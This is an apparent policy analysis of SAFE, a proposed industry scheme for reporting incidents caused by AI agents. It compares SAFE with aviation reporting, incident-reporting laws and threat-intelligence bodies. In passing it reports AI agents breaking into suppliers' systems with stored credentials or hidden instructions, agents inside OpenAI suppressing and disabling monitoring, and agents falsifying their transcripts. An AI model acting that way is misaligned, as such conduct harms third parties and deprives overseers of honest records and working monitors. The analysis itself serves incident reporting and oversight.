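Pilots have two separate protections. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using ASRS reports, or anything derived from them, to punish violations of its flight rules, except where they concern accidents or crimes. The second protection, a waiver of penalties, matters when the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as a controller. The FAA may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if all of the following are true:

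- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Gabriel Accascina, who criticized SAFE on CircleID, once used aviation's reporting system. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction to "remain clear" of restricted airspace, and he flew through a corner of it, thinking he had permission. The report he filed gave him limited immunity and gave NASA an example of a misunderstanding that could recur in more dangerous conditions.

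The waiver is FAA policy, set out in a circular that does not have the force of law, so TinyFish overstates it by calling it "statutory". Neither protection covers private lawsuits. Pilots have a more practical defence against those, because NASA destroys the original report and keeps nothing that links them to it.

At first, one report gave immunity to everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the immunity. He complained that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, a period in which the FAA completed 324. He also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms to protect themselves with. A congressman replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA within the 45-day limit. According to Eisenbraun, the compromise that followed protected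 only the person who filed the report and excluded anyone with an earlier violation. He worried that people with earlier violations would stop reporting. Even if they did, ASRS grew from about 400 reports a month in its early days to more than 8,800 in 2023. A fairly narrow immunity seems to have been enough to keep reports coming in, at least when combined with anonymity.

### What ASRS has achieved and what its data cannot show

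By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and was generally getting more than 10,000 a month. In February it received 8,846, 53% of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, projects about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, 85% of them forwarded by airlines from reporting programmes for their own staff. The growth of ASRS therefore partly reflects easier forwarding, not just greater trust. The forwarding also shows that companies will regularly pass on safety reports, though these are accounts by individuals, and NASA removes identifying details. ASRS costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a similar system for AI.

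Some of ASRS's effects are easy to trace. After pilots complained that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were dazzling them, ASRS issued an alert, and the mirrors were eventually repositioned. NASA also credits ASRS with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts crews to essential duties during critical parts of a flight. But NASA calls the number of accidents ASRS has prevented "unknowable".

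ASRS reports are also unsuitable for measuring how often something happens. The FAA warns that most are unverified, that many events go unreported, and that even senior pilots misjudge how far their aircraft drop in turbulence. It advises against using the data to determine trends.

Air traffic controllers' share of reports shows how large the bias can be. They filed 44.5% of the reports in a 1979 analysis that Eisenbraun cites. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, their share was about 1% by the late 2000s and rose to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, after they got their own reporting programme. In February 2026 it was 3%. Changes in safety can hardly explain swings this large. The shares mostly reflect who had a convenient way to report and a reason to use it. SAFE would have the same problem, so a company that filed 20 reports might be more honest, rather than more careless, than one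 that filed two.

### How SAFE differs

The table compares ASRS with the draft of SAFE, as Axios, SiliconANGLE, TinyFish and the Linux Foundation describe it.

| Feature | ASRS | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | NASA, which does not regulate aviation | The alliance |
| Reporter | An individual, who chooses whether to report | A company or other organisation, which must report once it has joined |
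| Identity protection | NASA returns the name, deletes identifying details and destroys the original | Confidential reports, with de-identification as a design principle but no published procedure |
| Immunity | The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement and waives some penalties | None |
| Exclusions | Accidents and crimes; the waiver also excludes deliberate violations and recent offenders | None reported |
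| Publication | Alerts, a newsletter, research and a public database of selected reports | Possible shared guidance, and a public report by the member within 30 days "when appropriate" |

As the exclusions row shows, ASRS does not protect people who report accidents or crimes, whereas many of SAFE's reportable events involve real harm, and some may involve crimes. If SAFE copied aviation's rules exactly, they might protect the retailer in the earlier example, whose agent made 400 failed login attempts, but they would be much less likely to protect the recruitment firm whose agent downloaded 3,000 student files. Aviation's experience is therefore a better argument for protecting companies that report near misses than for protecting companies that have already harmed someone.

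### Why a company is harder to hide than a pilot

Many pilots make similar mistakes, so ASRS can delete a pilot's name and airline, change the airport to the fictional "ZZZ", and still publish a useful account of a misheard instruction.

An agent trace contains far more identifying details than an aviation incident report, such as server names, accounts, internal tools and customers' files. Even without these, a combination of ordinary facts can identify a company. Suppose 40 SAFE members use the same harness, eight run it on the same cloud service, and only one of those eight is an insurer. Anyone who learned the harness, cloud service and industry from a report could work out which company had filed it. SAFE could leave out the harness, but then the other 39 members would not learn that their harness might have the same fault.

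ASRS faced a milder version of this problem. To win over aviation organisations, its founders agreed to remove the make and model of aircraft from the database, although some hazards affect only one model. According to the FAA, these details were removed until 1995.

NASA can also discard a reporter's name once its analysts have no more questions. SAFE would need to keep the reporting member's name for at least 90 days, to check whether the member had sent its update on repairs. The member would also have to preserve its own traces, so there would be no equivalent of destroying the original report.

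### The critics and Nvidia's reply

TinyFish argues that SAFE copies the form of aviation reporting without the protections that make it work. It quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so a member's preserved records could be used in a lawsuit. It says to "expect rational actors to behave rationally". Accascina likes the comparison with ASRS but finds no equivalent in the draft of NASA, which runs ASRS.

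The alliance could pay an independent body to receive the reports. As a private group, however, it has no power to stop a regulator or an injured company from taking legal action. Members could promise by contract not to use one another's reports in court, but this would not bind anyone else. Whether existing statutes offer any protection is a separate legal question.

Justin Philip Flores, replying to Accascina, doubted that lawmakers or voters would accept immunity for AI companies after this summer's incidents. He also pointed out that controllers and military radar can see what an aircraft does without a report, while an AI oversight body would depend on what companies volunteered. This considerably weakens the comparison with pilots, because a pilot who strays into restricted airspace has a fair chance of being caught and so benefits from a waiver, while a company that expects nobody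 to notice its agent's break-in gains little from one. Accascina called Flores's reply a "very good point" and answered only that SAFE would provide a common record where there is now none.

Nvidia's Soriano replies that people want to share. Axios describes this as a bet that the security industry's habit of sharing threat intelligence will make up for the lack of legal protection. Soriano presumably hears from many security teams, but he works for the scheme's main sponsor.

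Anthropic's disclosure in July is better evidence for his side, because no scheme had promised the company any protection. But the whole industry was under scrutiny at the time, so the disclosure may not show how companies act when there is less scrutiny.

The critics can cite a longer record, though it mostly concerns individuals who feared losing their licences. Aviation has a separate programme for companies, in which an airline that discloses an apparent violation directly to the FAA, under its own name, can receive a letter of correction instead of a civil penalty. This programme may be a more realistic model for serious AI incidents than ASRS, but only a regulator could offer one like it.

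### Lessons from other industries

Legal protection does not guarantee that companies will take part. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, modelled on ASRS. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and that some later left because they thought it was ineffective. The number of companies may understate the system's reach, since railways vary greatly in size. Participation is probably lower than in ASRS partly because the railway system relies on agreements between companies and their regulator, whereas a pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline. SAFE would likewise depend on each company deciding to join.

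Wei and Heim compare reporting systems along seven dimensions: their purpose, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens afterwards. Besides aviation and rail, their industries are nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, workplace safety and healthcare. Several of their findings bear directly on SAFE:

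- Systems that try both to learn from incidents and to hold someone responsible are rare, because the two aims usually call for opposite designs. SAFE promises learning without blame, but its members would also publish reports that could be used to blame them.
- Compulsory reporting generally covers severe harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. SAFE would make members report both, although it could hardly ever prove that a member had hidden a near miss.
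- Companies exploit gaps in definitions. Some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the encryption key had been stolen too. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the gap.
- Fear of lawsuits affects records as well as reports. Firms that expect their documents to be used against them may deliberately keep fewer. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law protected their reports from disclosure in court.

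The physicians were predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly. Wei and Heim also doubt that aviation's voluntary model suits AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, their products cause harm in many different sectors, and the industry has almost no unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. Their study does not assess whether incident reporting for AI is worthwhile. It also excludes cases in which outsiders compromise an AI system, so it is less useful for incidents in which an attacker has tricked an agent.

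The findings in Wei and Heim's study on who should report may be the most useful to SAFE's drafters. The study's longer version cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten other sources contributed. Air traffic organisation staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. SAFE would rely mainly on the company whose agent caused the incident, which has the most to lose by reporting.

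SAFE could also accept reports from individual employees, such as the engineer who let the retailer's agent continue for an hour after the first alert. Readers might still recognise her employer from the details, but she would be one of many engineers, and ASRS has shown that an independent body can protect individuals who report. She would still need protection from her employer, and a promise of confidentiality from an alliance of technology companies might not provide it.

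## What the law already requires and protects

SAFE would add to its members' duties without changing the law. According to the Linux Foundation and TinyFish, existing duties to notify would still apply, and regulators and affected organisations would keep their legal rights. The draft reportedly excludes intentional or criminal conduct from the confidential channel, though most accounts mention no exclusions.

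This exclusion could be awkward to apply, because intent would affect whether a report stays confidential but not whether a member must make it. US federal law makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally without authorisation. A company whose agent gets into a supplier's database by mistake is probably not breaking that law. A manager who lets an agent keep scanning a live target after starting to suspect that it is out of bounds is more likely to be breaking it, and continued probing of this kind is one of SAFE's reportable events. The company would have to judge its own employee's intent before it knew whether the report would stay confidential.

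### Who already has to report

Suppose the billing agent that used a stored password to enter a supplier's database also copied a few hundred records containing people's names and addresses. Nobody was hurt and the supplier kept operating. The table shows which rules would cover this incident.

| Rule | Who reports | Main deadline | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover the billing agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
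| SAFE draft | The member running the agent | Four business days, after an immediate warning to the supplier | Proposal only | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days from discovery | In force | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Starts on 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Signed; accounts of the start date differ | No |
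| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The model's developer | "Without undue delay" | In force | Probably not, as the harm is too small |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | 15 days, or less for the worst incidents | Due in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone it | No |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | The organisation responsible for the data | 72 hours from awareness | In force | Yes, if the EU's rules apply to the supplier and people are at risk |
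| US securities rule | Listed companies | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material | In force | Only if the supplier is listed and the breach matters to investors |
| US critical-infrastructure rule | Operators of critical infrastructure | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | No duty until a final rule takes effect | Only if the supplier is covered and the incident is substantial |

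SAFE is the only one of these aimed at an ordinary company whose agent has entered somebody else's system. The AI laws cover companies that build models or high-risk systems. The data protection, securities and infrastructure rules mostly put the duty to report on the organisation that suffered the breach, so a breach it does not notice may go unreported.

SAFE's duty to warn would therefore help the supplier meet its own obligations. It would also put the supplier under time pressure, because a clear warning may make it "aware" of the breach and start the GDPR's 72-hour deadline. If a member sent a vague warning on a Friday evening and the list of copied records a week later, the 72 hours could run out before the list arrived.

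### Why the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside the state laws

The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. The text of the Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has four categories:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
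- Developers lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so they apply to a handful of large developers and not to the insurers, retailers and software firms that might join SAFE.

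Only the fourth category could plausibly have covered July's intrusion. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each of its elements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that reporting was arguably not mandatory. They thought the models might have been deceptive, although it was not yet public whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The exception for evaluations arguably did not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy, because the intrusion caused limited financial loss and no injuries.

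California's officials reached the same conclusion. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and one of its deputy directors told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Two weeks later METR found that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, which strengthens the argument about deception but does not change the one about catastrophic risk. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

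Even a reportable incident would have produced little information. A report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York requires the same four items, and so does Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Another company could not tell from these which safeguard had failed. SAFE calls for far more detail, with a list of traces, permissions and configurations, and its triggers require neither proof of deception nor an injury. Arnold and Llerena want laws to move in this direction by requiring reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures, including in models that are not yet public. They would also let a company file a simple notice first and a fuller account once it has dealt with the incident, which is roughly how SAFE's schedule works.

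But the state laws have penalties. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. SAFE could presumably do little more than expel a member.

New York's law also defines when the reporting period begins, which published accounts of SAFE leave open. The 72 hours run from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a developer cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. SAFE could borrow this wording, though a rule based on reasonable suspicion would start the period even earlier.

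Illinois requires reports to its emergency agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) appears to start the reporting duty in January 2028, while other accounts say the law takes effect in January 2027. Some of the law's duties may begin a year after it takes effect.

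The laws may also get stricter. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the company's request for stronger rules after the intrusion. If California lowered its threshold to cover any break-in by a developer's model, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to report to the state even if they never joined SAFE. Companies that only use such models would still have no similar duty.

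### European and federal rules

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI come closer to covering an intrusion like July's. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers a year later. The AI Act counts an incident as serious only if it leads to considerable harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act's voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and seems to count cyberattacks by a model as such breaches. A developer that has signed the code would find it harder to argue that it didn't have to report a break-in by its model at another company.

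Under the GDPR, an organisation must tell its data protection authority about a breach of personal data within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches. SAFE's 72-hour deadline is for notifying customers, so a member that meets it could still break the law by not notifying the data protection authority.

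The US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule sets the same four-business-day deadline that SAFE sets for its confidential report, but the rule's four days start when a listed company decides that an incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule also concerns threats to the company's own systems and data, so a company whose agent broke into a supplier might have nothing to file, even if the supplier was badly harmed.

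The critical-infrastructure rule comes from a 2022 law that requires companies in sectors such as energy and healthcare to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties begin only when the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency completes the detailed rule. The agency published a proposal in 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline and set a new target of May 2026. Whether the agency met that target is unconfirmed.

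### What the 2015 Act shields

The main American protection for companies that share security information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It covers "cyber threat indicators", which are information needed to describe or identify a threat or a weakness, and "defensive measures", which detect, prevent or reduce one. The Act covers sharing between private organisations as well as with the federal government, so SAFE could be a recipient.

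A company that follows the Act's conditions gets three main benefits. Courts must dismiss lawsuits over the act of sharing or receiving the material. Competitors can exchange it for security purposes without breaking antitrust law, which would matter in an alliance with many rival security vendors. If the material reaches the government, it is exempt from public-records requests. The Act also limits how regulators can use the material against a company, but only if the company's activity was lawful, so this limit may not apply to a break-in.

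The protection against lawsuits covers only the sharing of information about an incident. In the earlier example, an insurer's agent found a leftover login token and used it to open a garage's customer list. If the insurer's report to SAFE qualified, the garage could not sue the insurer for revealing that the garage's tokens lasted 30 days. It could still sue over the break-in, which is likely the lawsuit the insurer fears most.

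The Act has also become unreliable, having lapsed a handful of times in the past two years. In early December 2026 it was in force only until 11 December, and banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech. On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill with another short extension (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

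Material shared while the Act is in force stays protected if the Act later expires. A report filed during a lapse may not be protected, and a member could not meet SAFE's four-day deadline if it waited for Congress to renew the Act. The alliance should probably write its reporting rules without assuming that the Act will be in force.

### Whether SAFE's material qualifies

The definitions fit some of SAFE's material well, although Congress wrote them with human attackers in mind and courts have apparently had few chances to interpret them.

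| Material | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction that made an agent ignore its limits | Indicator | It shows a method of defeating a security control |
| The part of a trace that shows how the agent got in | Probably an indicator | It may be needed to describe the weakness |
| A finding that credentials outlived their tasks | Probably an indicator | The Act counts flaws in processes and procedures as vulnerabilities, as well as flaws in software |
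| A rule that detects logins after a task has ended | Defensive measure | It detects the use of a known weakness |
| The rest of the trace, such as customers' complaints | Not protected | Nobody needs it to understand the threat |
| An account of why staff let the agent continue | Doubtful | It may describe a poor decision more than a flawed procedure |

A company that sends SAFE a complete agent trace could therefore lose its protection for at least part of the material. The trace might run to thousands of steps, only 20 of which explain the intrusion. The Act also requires companies to remove personal information that they know is not directly related to a threat, and the billing agent's trace would contain a lot of such information.

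Control-failure reports fit the Act better because they describe vulnerabilities, which don't require an attacker. The Act defines a vulnerability as a feature that could help someone get past a security control, so a password that opens two companies' databases qualifies no matter who uses it. The Act defines a threat partly as an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security of a system or its information, and lawyers could dispute whether an agent that misread its instructions was making such an effort.

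SAFE could use this by splitting its report form into two parts. The first would contain the weakness, the relevant steps of the trace and the proposed fix, written to meet the Act's definitions. The second would contain the incident's history and the staff's decisions, and members would submit it knowing that this part might not be protected. Reviewers need both parts, but a company's lawyers would find the first much easier to approve.

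### How evidence could reach a court or regulator

In an American lawsuit, a process called discovery lets each side demand documents from the other if they are relevant, not privileged and worth the cost of producing. If the supplier sued over the billing agent's intrusion, it could ask for the prompts, the trace and the permissions, which are the records SAFE would have told the company to keep. A confidentiality agreement between the company and SAFE would not prevent this. A judge could restrict who saw the documents, but the supplier's side would still receive them.

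The supplier could also subpoena whoever ran SAFE, since courts can order people outside a lawsuit to produce documents. That body might hold reports from dozens of companies, and a lawyer trying to show that the billing company had ignored a well-known danger would want the other companies' reports too. SAFE could reduce the risk by deleting identifying details early and on a fixed schedule, but it would have to keep anything a court had demanded.

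TinyFish treats the preserved telemetry as the main danger. That seems overstated for serious incidents, because a company that expects a lawsuit must already keep the relevant records, and courts can punish it for losing them. SAFE's rule would change more for near misses, which rarely lead anyone to expect a lawsuit. It would also create new documents, such as an analysis of control failures. A trace records that an agent opened a database, but the analysis might include a plain statement that the company should have prevented it.

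Involving lawyers would not necessarily keep such an analysis out of court. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One, now a member of the alliance, to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. The bank argued that the report was prepared for litigation, but the court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar one anyway for business reasons. A report that SAFE's rules required within four business days would be even harder to present as prepared for litigation.

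Regulators can act before a lawsuit is filed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion and sued the company on 16 November 2026. The complaint called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

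SAFE played no part in the case, but the case shows how voluntary disclosures can be used in a lawsuit. Bonta cited OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published as evidence of good faith. Its publications may therefore help both sides, and it is too early to know which will benefit more. Other companies' lawyers will have noticed that publishing this information did not prevent the lawsuit.

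The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair or deceptive business practices, can also demand documents and testimony during an investigation. If it demanded records about incidents and safeguards, that could include most of what a SAFE member had preserved, and executives might have to explain under oath why their company's public report differed from its confidential one.

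The alliance cannot waive penalties as aviation's regulator does, but Congress has already written a protection that would suit SAFE better than the 2015 Act's. The 2022 infrastructure law keeps a company's incident report to the government, along with drafts and other records made solely to prepare it, out of evidence and discovery. It does not protect the underlying records. If Congress extended this protection to SAFE, the billing company could write frankly about its mistakes, and the supplier could still get the trace it needed to prove its losses.

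## How SAFE differs from existing threat-intelligence bodies

To bring companies into SAFE, the alliance is relying on the security industry's habit of sharing threat intelligence, Axios reported. Companies formed that habit in organisations that mostly collect evidence about outside attackers. Some of these organisations are about 25 years old, so there is a record of what members will share, on what terms and with what results.

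### How an indicator travels

Suppose criminals email staff at a bank in Ohio a link to a fake login page. The bank's security team finds the internet address of the server behind the page, which is an indicator that other banks can search for. The bank belongs to FS-ISAC, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, which date from 2022, the address could reach a bank in Oslo in four steps:

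1. The Ohio bank submits the address with a short description, and marks how far the information may travel.
2. FS-ISAC's software confirms who sent it, extracts the address and checks it against other sources. These might show that the same server hosts four more fake pages.
3. FS-ISAC publishes an alert to its members without naming the Ohio bank, unless the bank has agreed to be named.
4. The Oslo bank's software collects the address from an automated feed, blocks connections to it and searches old logs. If an employee in Oslo visited the page on Tuesday, the bank can reset that person's password.

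The automated feed needs a common format. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard for describing threats in a form software can read. A STIX record for the fake page would contain the pattern to look for, the date from which it is valid and, optionally, an expiry date. Members receive records through TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), with their software regularly checking a TAXII server for records added since its last visit. The standards body OASIS maintains both standards, and its *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* sets requirements for products that exchange STIX records.

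The marking in the first step is one of the four colours listed in FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*. Only the original recipients may see RED information. A member may share AMBER information with its own staff who need it and with service providers contractually bound to keep it confidential. GREEN information may also go to peers and trusted government partners, but not onto public channels. Anyone may see WHITE information, which the current international version of the protocol calls CLEAR. If the Ohio bank forgot to choose a colour, FS-ISAC would treat the address as AMBER.

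The protocol works by agreement, since a colour does not stop anyone from forwarding an email. The source chooses the colour, which suits a bank reporting a criminal. If SAFE adopted the protocol unchanged, a company whose agent had broken into a supplier could mark its report RED and keep the lesson from everyone else. SAFE could avoid this by letting members restrict their raw evidence but not the general advice that reviewers draw from it.

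### The sector centres

FS-ISAC has more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries, according to its *Year in Review 2025* (2026). Members are banks, other regulated financial firms and their trade associations. Fees depend on membership tier, and lower tiers pay extra for automated feeds. American banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can sign up for critical alerts only.

FS-ISAC members can voluntarily share phishing attempts, intrusions, undisclosed software flaws, detection rules and lessons from past incidents. Regulators' staff cannot use its channels unless they are specifically authorised and need the information for a purpose such as protecting their agency's systems. FS-ISAC works with government cybersecurity centres and the police, but gives them a member's information only with that member's explicit permission.

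Technology companies have a similar body, IT-ISAC, founded in 2000. Members exchange indicators and descriptions of attackers' methods, and can use more than 250 "playbooks" that explain how particular groups operate. Dues start at $3,000 a year, and government agencies and individuals cannot join, according to IT-ISAC. Many of SAFE's likely members would qualify to join, because IT-ISAC accepts makers and providers of almost any IT product or service.

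IT-ISAC's *Membership Agreement* does not require members to disclose anything. It treats submissions as anonymous unless the member chooses otherwise, and as non-confidential unless the member marks them confidential. FS-ISAC has the opposite, more cautious default on confidentiality, so SAFE should not assume that companies from different sectors will interpret an unmarked report in the same way.

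IT-ISAC's "Trending & Analysis Only" confidentiality class would suit SAFE well. When a member marks information this way, IT-ISAC's analysts may look for patterns in it but will not distribute the original to other members. If an insurer submitted an agent trace on these terms, its competitors would see only the analysts' conclusions.

The agreement offers little compensation if this confidentiality fails. It caps IT-ISAC's liability for a breach at twice the member's dues for the previous 12 months, so a company paying $3,000 a year could recover at most $6,000. An older IT-ISAC brochure lists top-tier dues of $25,000, which would raise the cap to $50,000. That may be acceptable for a leaked list of malicious addresses, but a company could lose millions if a report of its own agent breaking into a supplier leaked. SAFE would probably need either a higher cap or much tighter control over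 who reads reports.

The 2015 information-sharing Act also protects members of both centres while it remains in force. Neither centre promises that reports will stay out of court. Under FS-ISAC's rules, anyone who receives a subpoena for another member's information should try to give advance notice, so that those affected can ask a judge to limit the disclosure. SAFE could copy that rule without a change in the law.

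### The Cyber Threat Alliance

Security companies have their own non-profit exchange, the Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA). Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec began it in 2014 with a handshake agreement, according to *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA* (Whitbey, 2026). This was unusual for direct rivals, because threat intelligence was then a closely guarded competitive advantage. Whitbey works for Palo Alto Networks and helped set up the CTA, and her account is celebratory. She writes that the founders spent years on governance, legal terms and bylaws before the CTA became an independent organisation in 2017.

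The Cyber Threat Alliance says its members use an automated platform to exchange intelligence that they can build into their customers' defences almost immediately. Members also warn one another about research findings. If one member discovers a new type of malware, its competitors can protect their customers too.

Unlike the ISACs, the CTA requires members to contribute. In its early years, each company had to supply at least 1,000 new malware samples a day. The CTA later adopted a points system that also rewards context, such as which group used a file. Requiring contributions helps prevent companies from taking others' intelligence without sharing their own. Members also pay fees. According to membership terms quoted in the forum thread *How threat intelligence is shared between vendors*, these are based on global revenue, and some companies can pay less if they give up eligibility for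 the board.

A minimum number of incident reports would be a bad rule for SAFE. Large security companies see new malware every day, but a company with well-controlled agents might go a year without a reportable event. Under a quota, it would have to invent trivial near misses or lose its membership, while a careless company would qualify easily. SAFE could instead require each member to run a few of its published tests every year and share the results. Every member could do this, and SAFE would learn which controls fail before those failures cause an incident.

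### Sharing through the US government

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a service that the 2015 Act required. Companies and government agencies send indicators to AIS, which distributes them to the other participants through a machine-readable feed. Joining is free, sharing is voluntary, and the Act legally protects companies that follow its conditions. CISA also publishes a list of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which anyone can use to decide what to fix first.

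ISACs relay much of the government's information. FS-ISAC, for example, keeps two liaisons at CISA's operations centre and passes federal alerts to its members. Public funding for this kind of work is not secure. MS-ISAC, which serves American state and local governments, has lost its federal funding and now charges membership fees. The future of AIS is also uncertain, as the audits discussed below show.

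### The main differences

| | FS-ISAC and IT-ISAC | Cyber Threat Alliance | CISA's AIS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Firms in one sector | Security companies | Companies and government agencies | AI developers, their customers, suppliers, researchers and others |
| What they exchange | Indicators, attackers' methods, software flaws, lessons | Malware, indicators, early research findings | Indicators and defensive measures | Incident reports, evidence and control failures |
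| Duty to share | None | A minimum contribution | None | Every reportable event, with deadlines |
| Usual position of the reporter | Victim or target | Observer of attacks on its customers | Victim or observer | Operator of the AI system that caused the incident |
| Funding | Members' dues | Members' fees | Federal budget | Not known |
| Legal cover | The 2015 Act and membership contracts | The 2015 Act and membership contracts | The 2015 Act | The 2015 Act for some material; no safe harbour of its own |
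| Government's role | Outside partner | Outside partner | Runs the service | Observer without control |

SAFE would therefore require more from participants than any of these bodies does, and offer them less certain protection. Funding is a serious gap because SAFE's reviews would need people who can spend days on one incident, whereas an ISAC can distribute addresses mostly by machine.

SAFE is also hard to classify. Slides from a May workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards agency, distinguish information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions, so that everyone can learn. Incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority within a set time. SAFE sets deadlines, as incident reporting does, but its purpose is information sharing, and no public authority receives the reports.

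### Reporting as a victim and reporting as the operator

FS-ISAC's rules do not prevent a bank from reporting harm that its own systems caused, and a category such as "lessons learned" is wide enough to include it. A company can also be both a victim and the source of an attack, as when criminals take over a bank's server and use it to attack other banks, or when a company's agent obeys instructions that an outsider hid in an email. Both of these cases involve a criminal, but SAFE is also meant for incidents that do not, such as when an agent finds an old password and uses it without any outside interference.

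This first affects companies' willingness to report. The Ohio bank gives up little by sharing the address of a fake login page, and it may get useful information back within the hour. FS-ISAC's *Incident Response* promises affected firms intelligence, analysis and guidance during a major incident. FS-ISAC also gives annual awards to people who share well. By contrast, a company that reports its own agent to SAFE is more likely to face a legal claim.

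Financial firms were at first reluctant to put their names to the information they shared, and this discouraged others from sharing, according to Denise Anderson, who runs the health-care ISAC and chairs the National Council of ISACs. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Anderson told the RSAC 2026 security conference that FS-ISAC made sharing easier, and that members shared more when they saw who was taking part. Her account suggests that visible participation builds trust. SAFE's confidential reports would not make participation visible by themselves, but its founding companies could announce how many reports each had filed, or publish one of their own near misses under their names.

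Joining a threat-intelligence body is still easier than contributing to it. The retail and hospitality ISAC had 333 core members at the end of 2025, and 59% of its members were actively sharing intelligence, according to RH-ISAC (2026). About four in ten mainly read what others shared, even though most reports there concern wrongdoing by someone other than the member reporting it.

SAFE also differs in how well it can keep a contributor anonymous. FS-ISAC can remove the Ohio bank's name without making the address less useful, and only FS-ISAC has to know who supplied it. Under SAFE, the operator must warn the affected organisation, which may not belong to SAFE and would have no obvious duty to keep the operator's name secret. De-identifying the report would hide the operator from other SAFE members, but not from the affected organisation, which is the most likely to sue.

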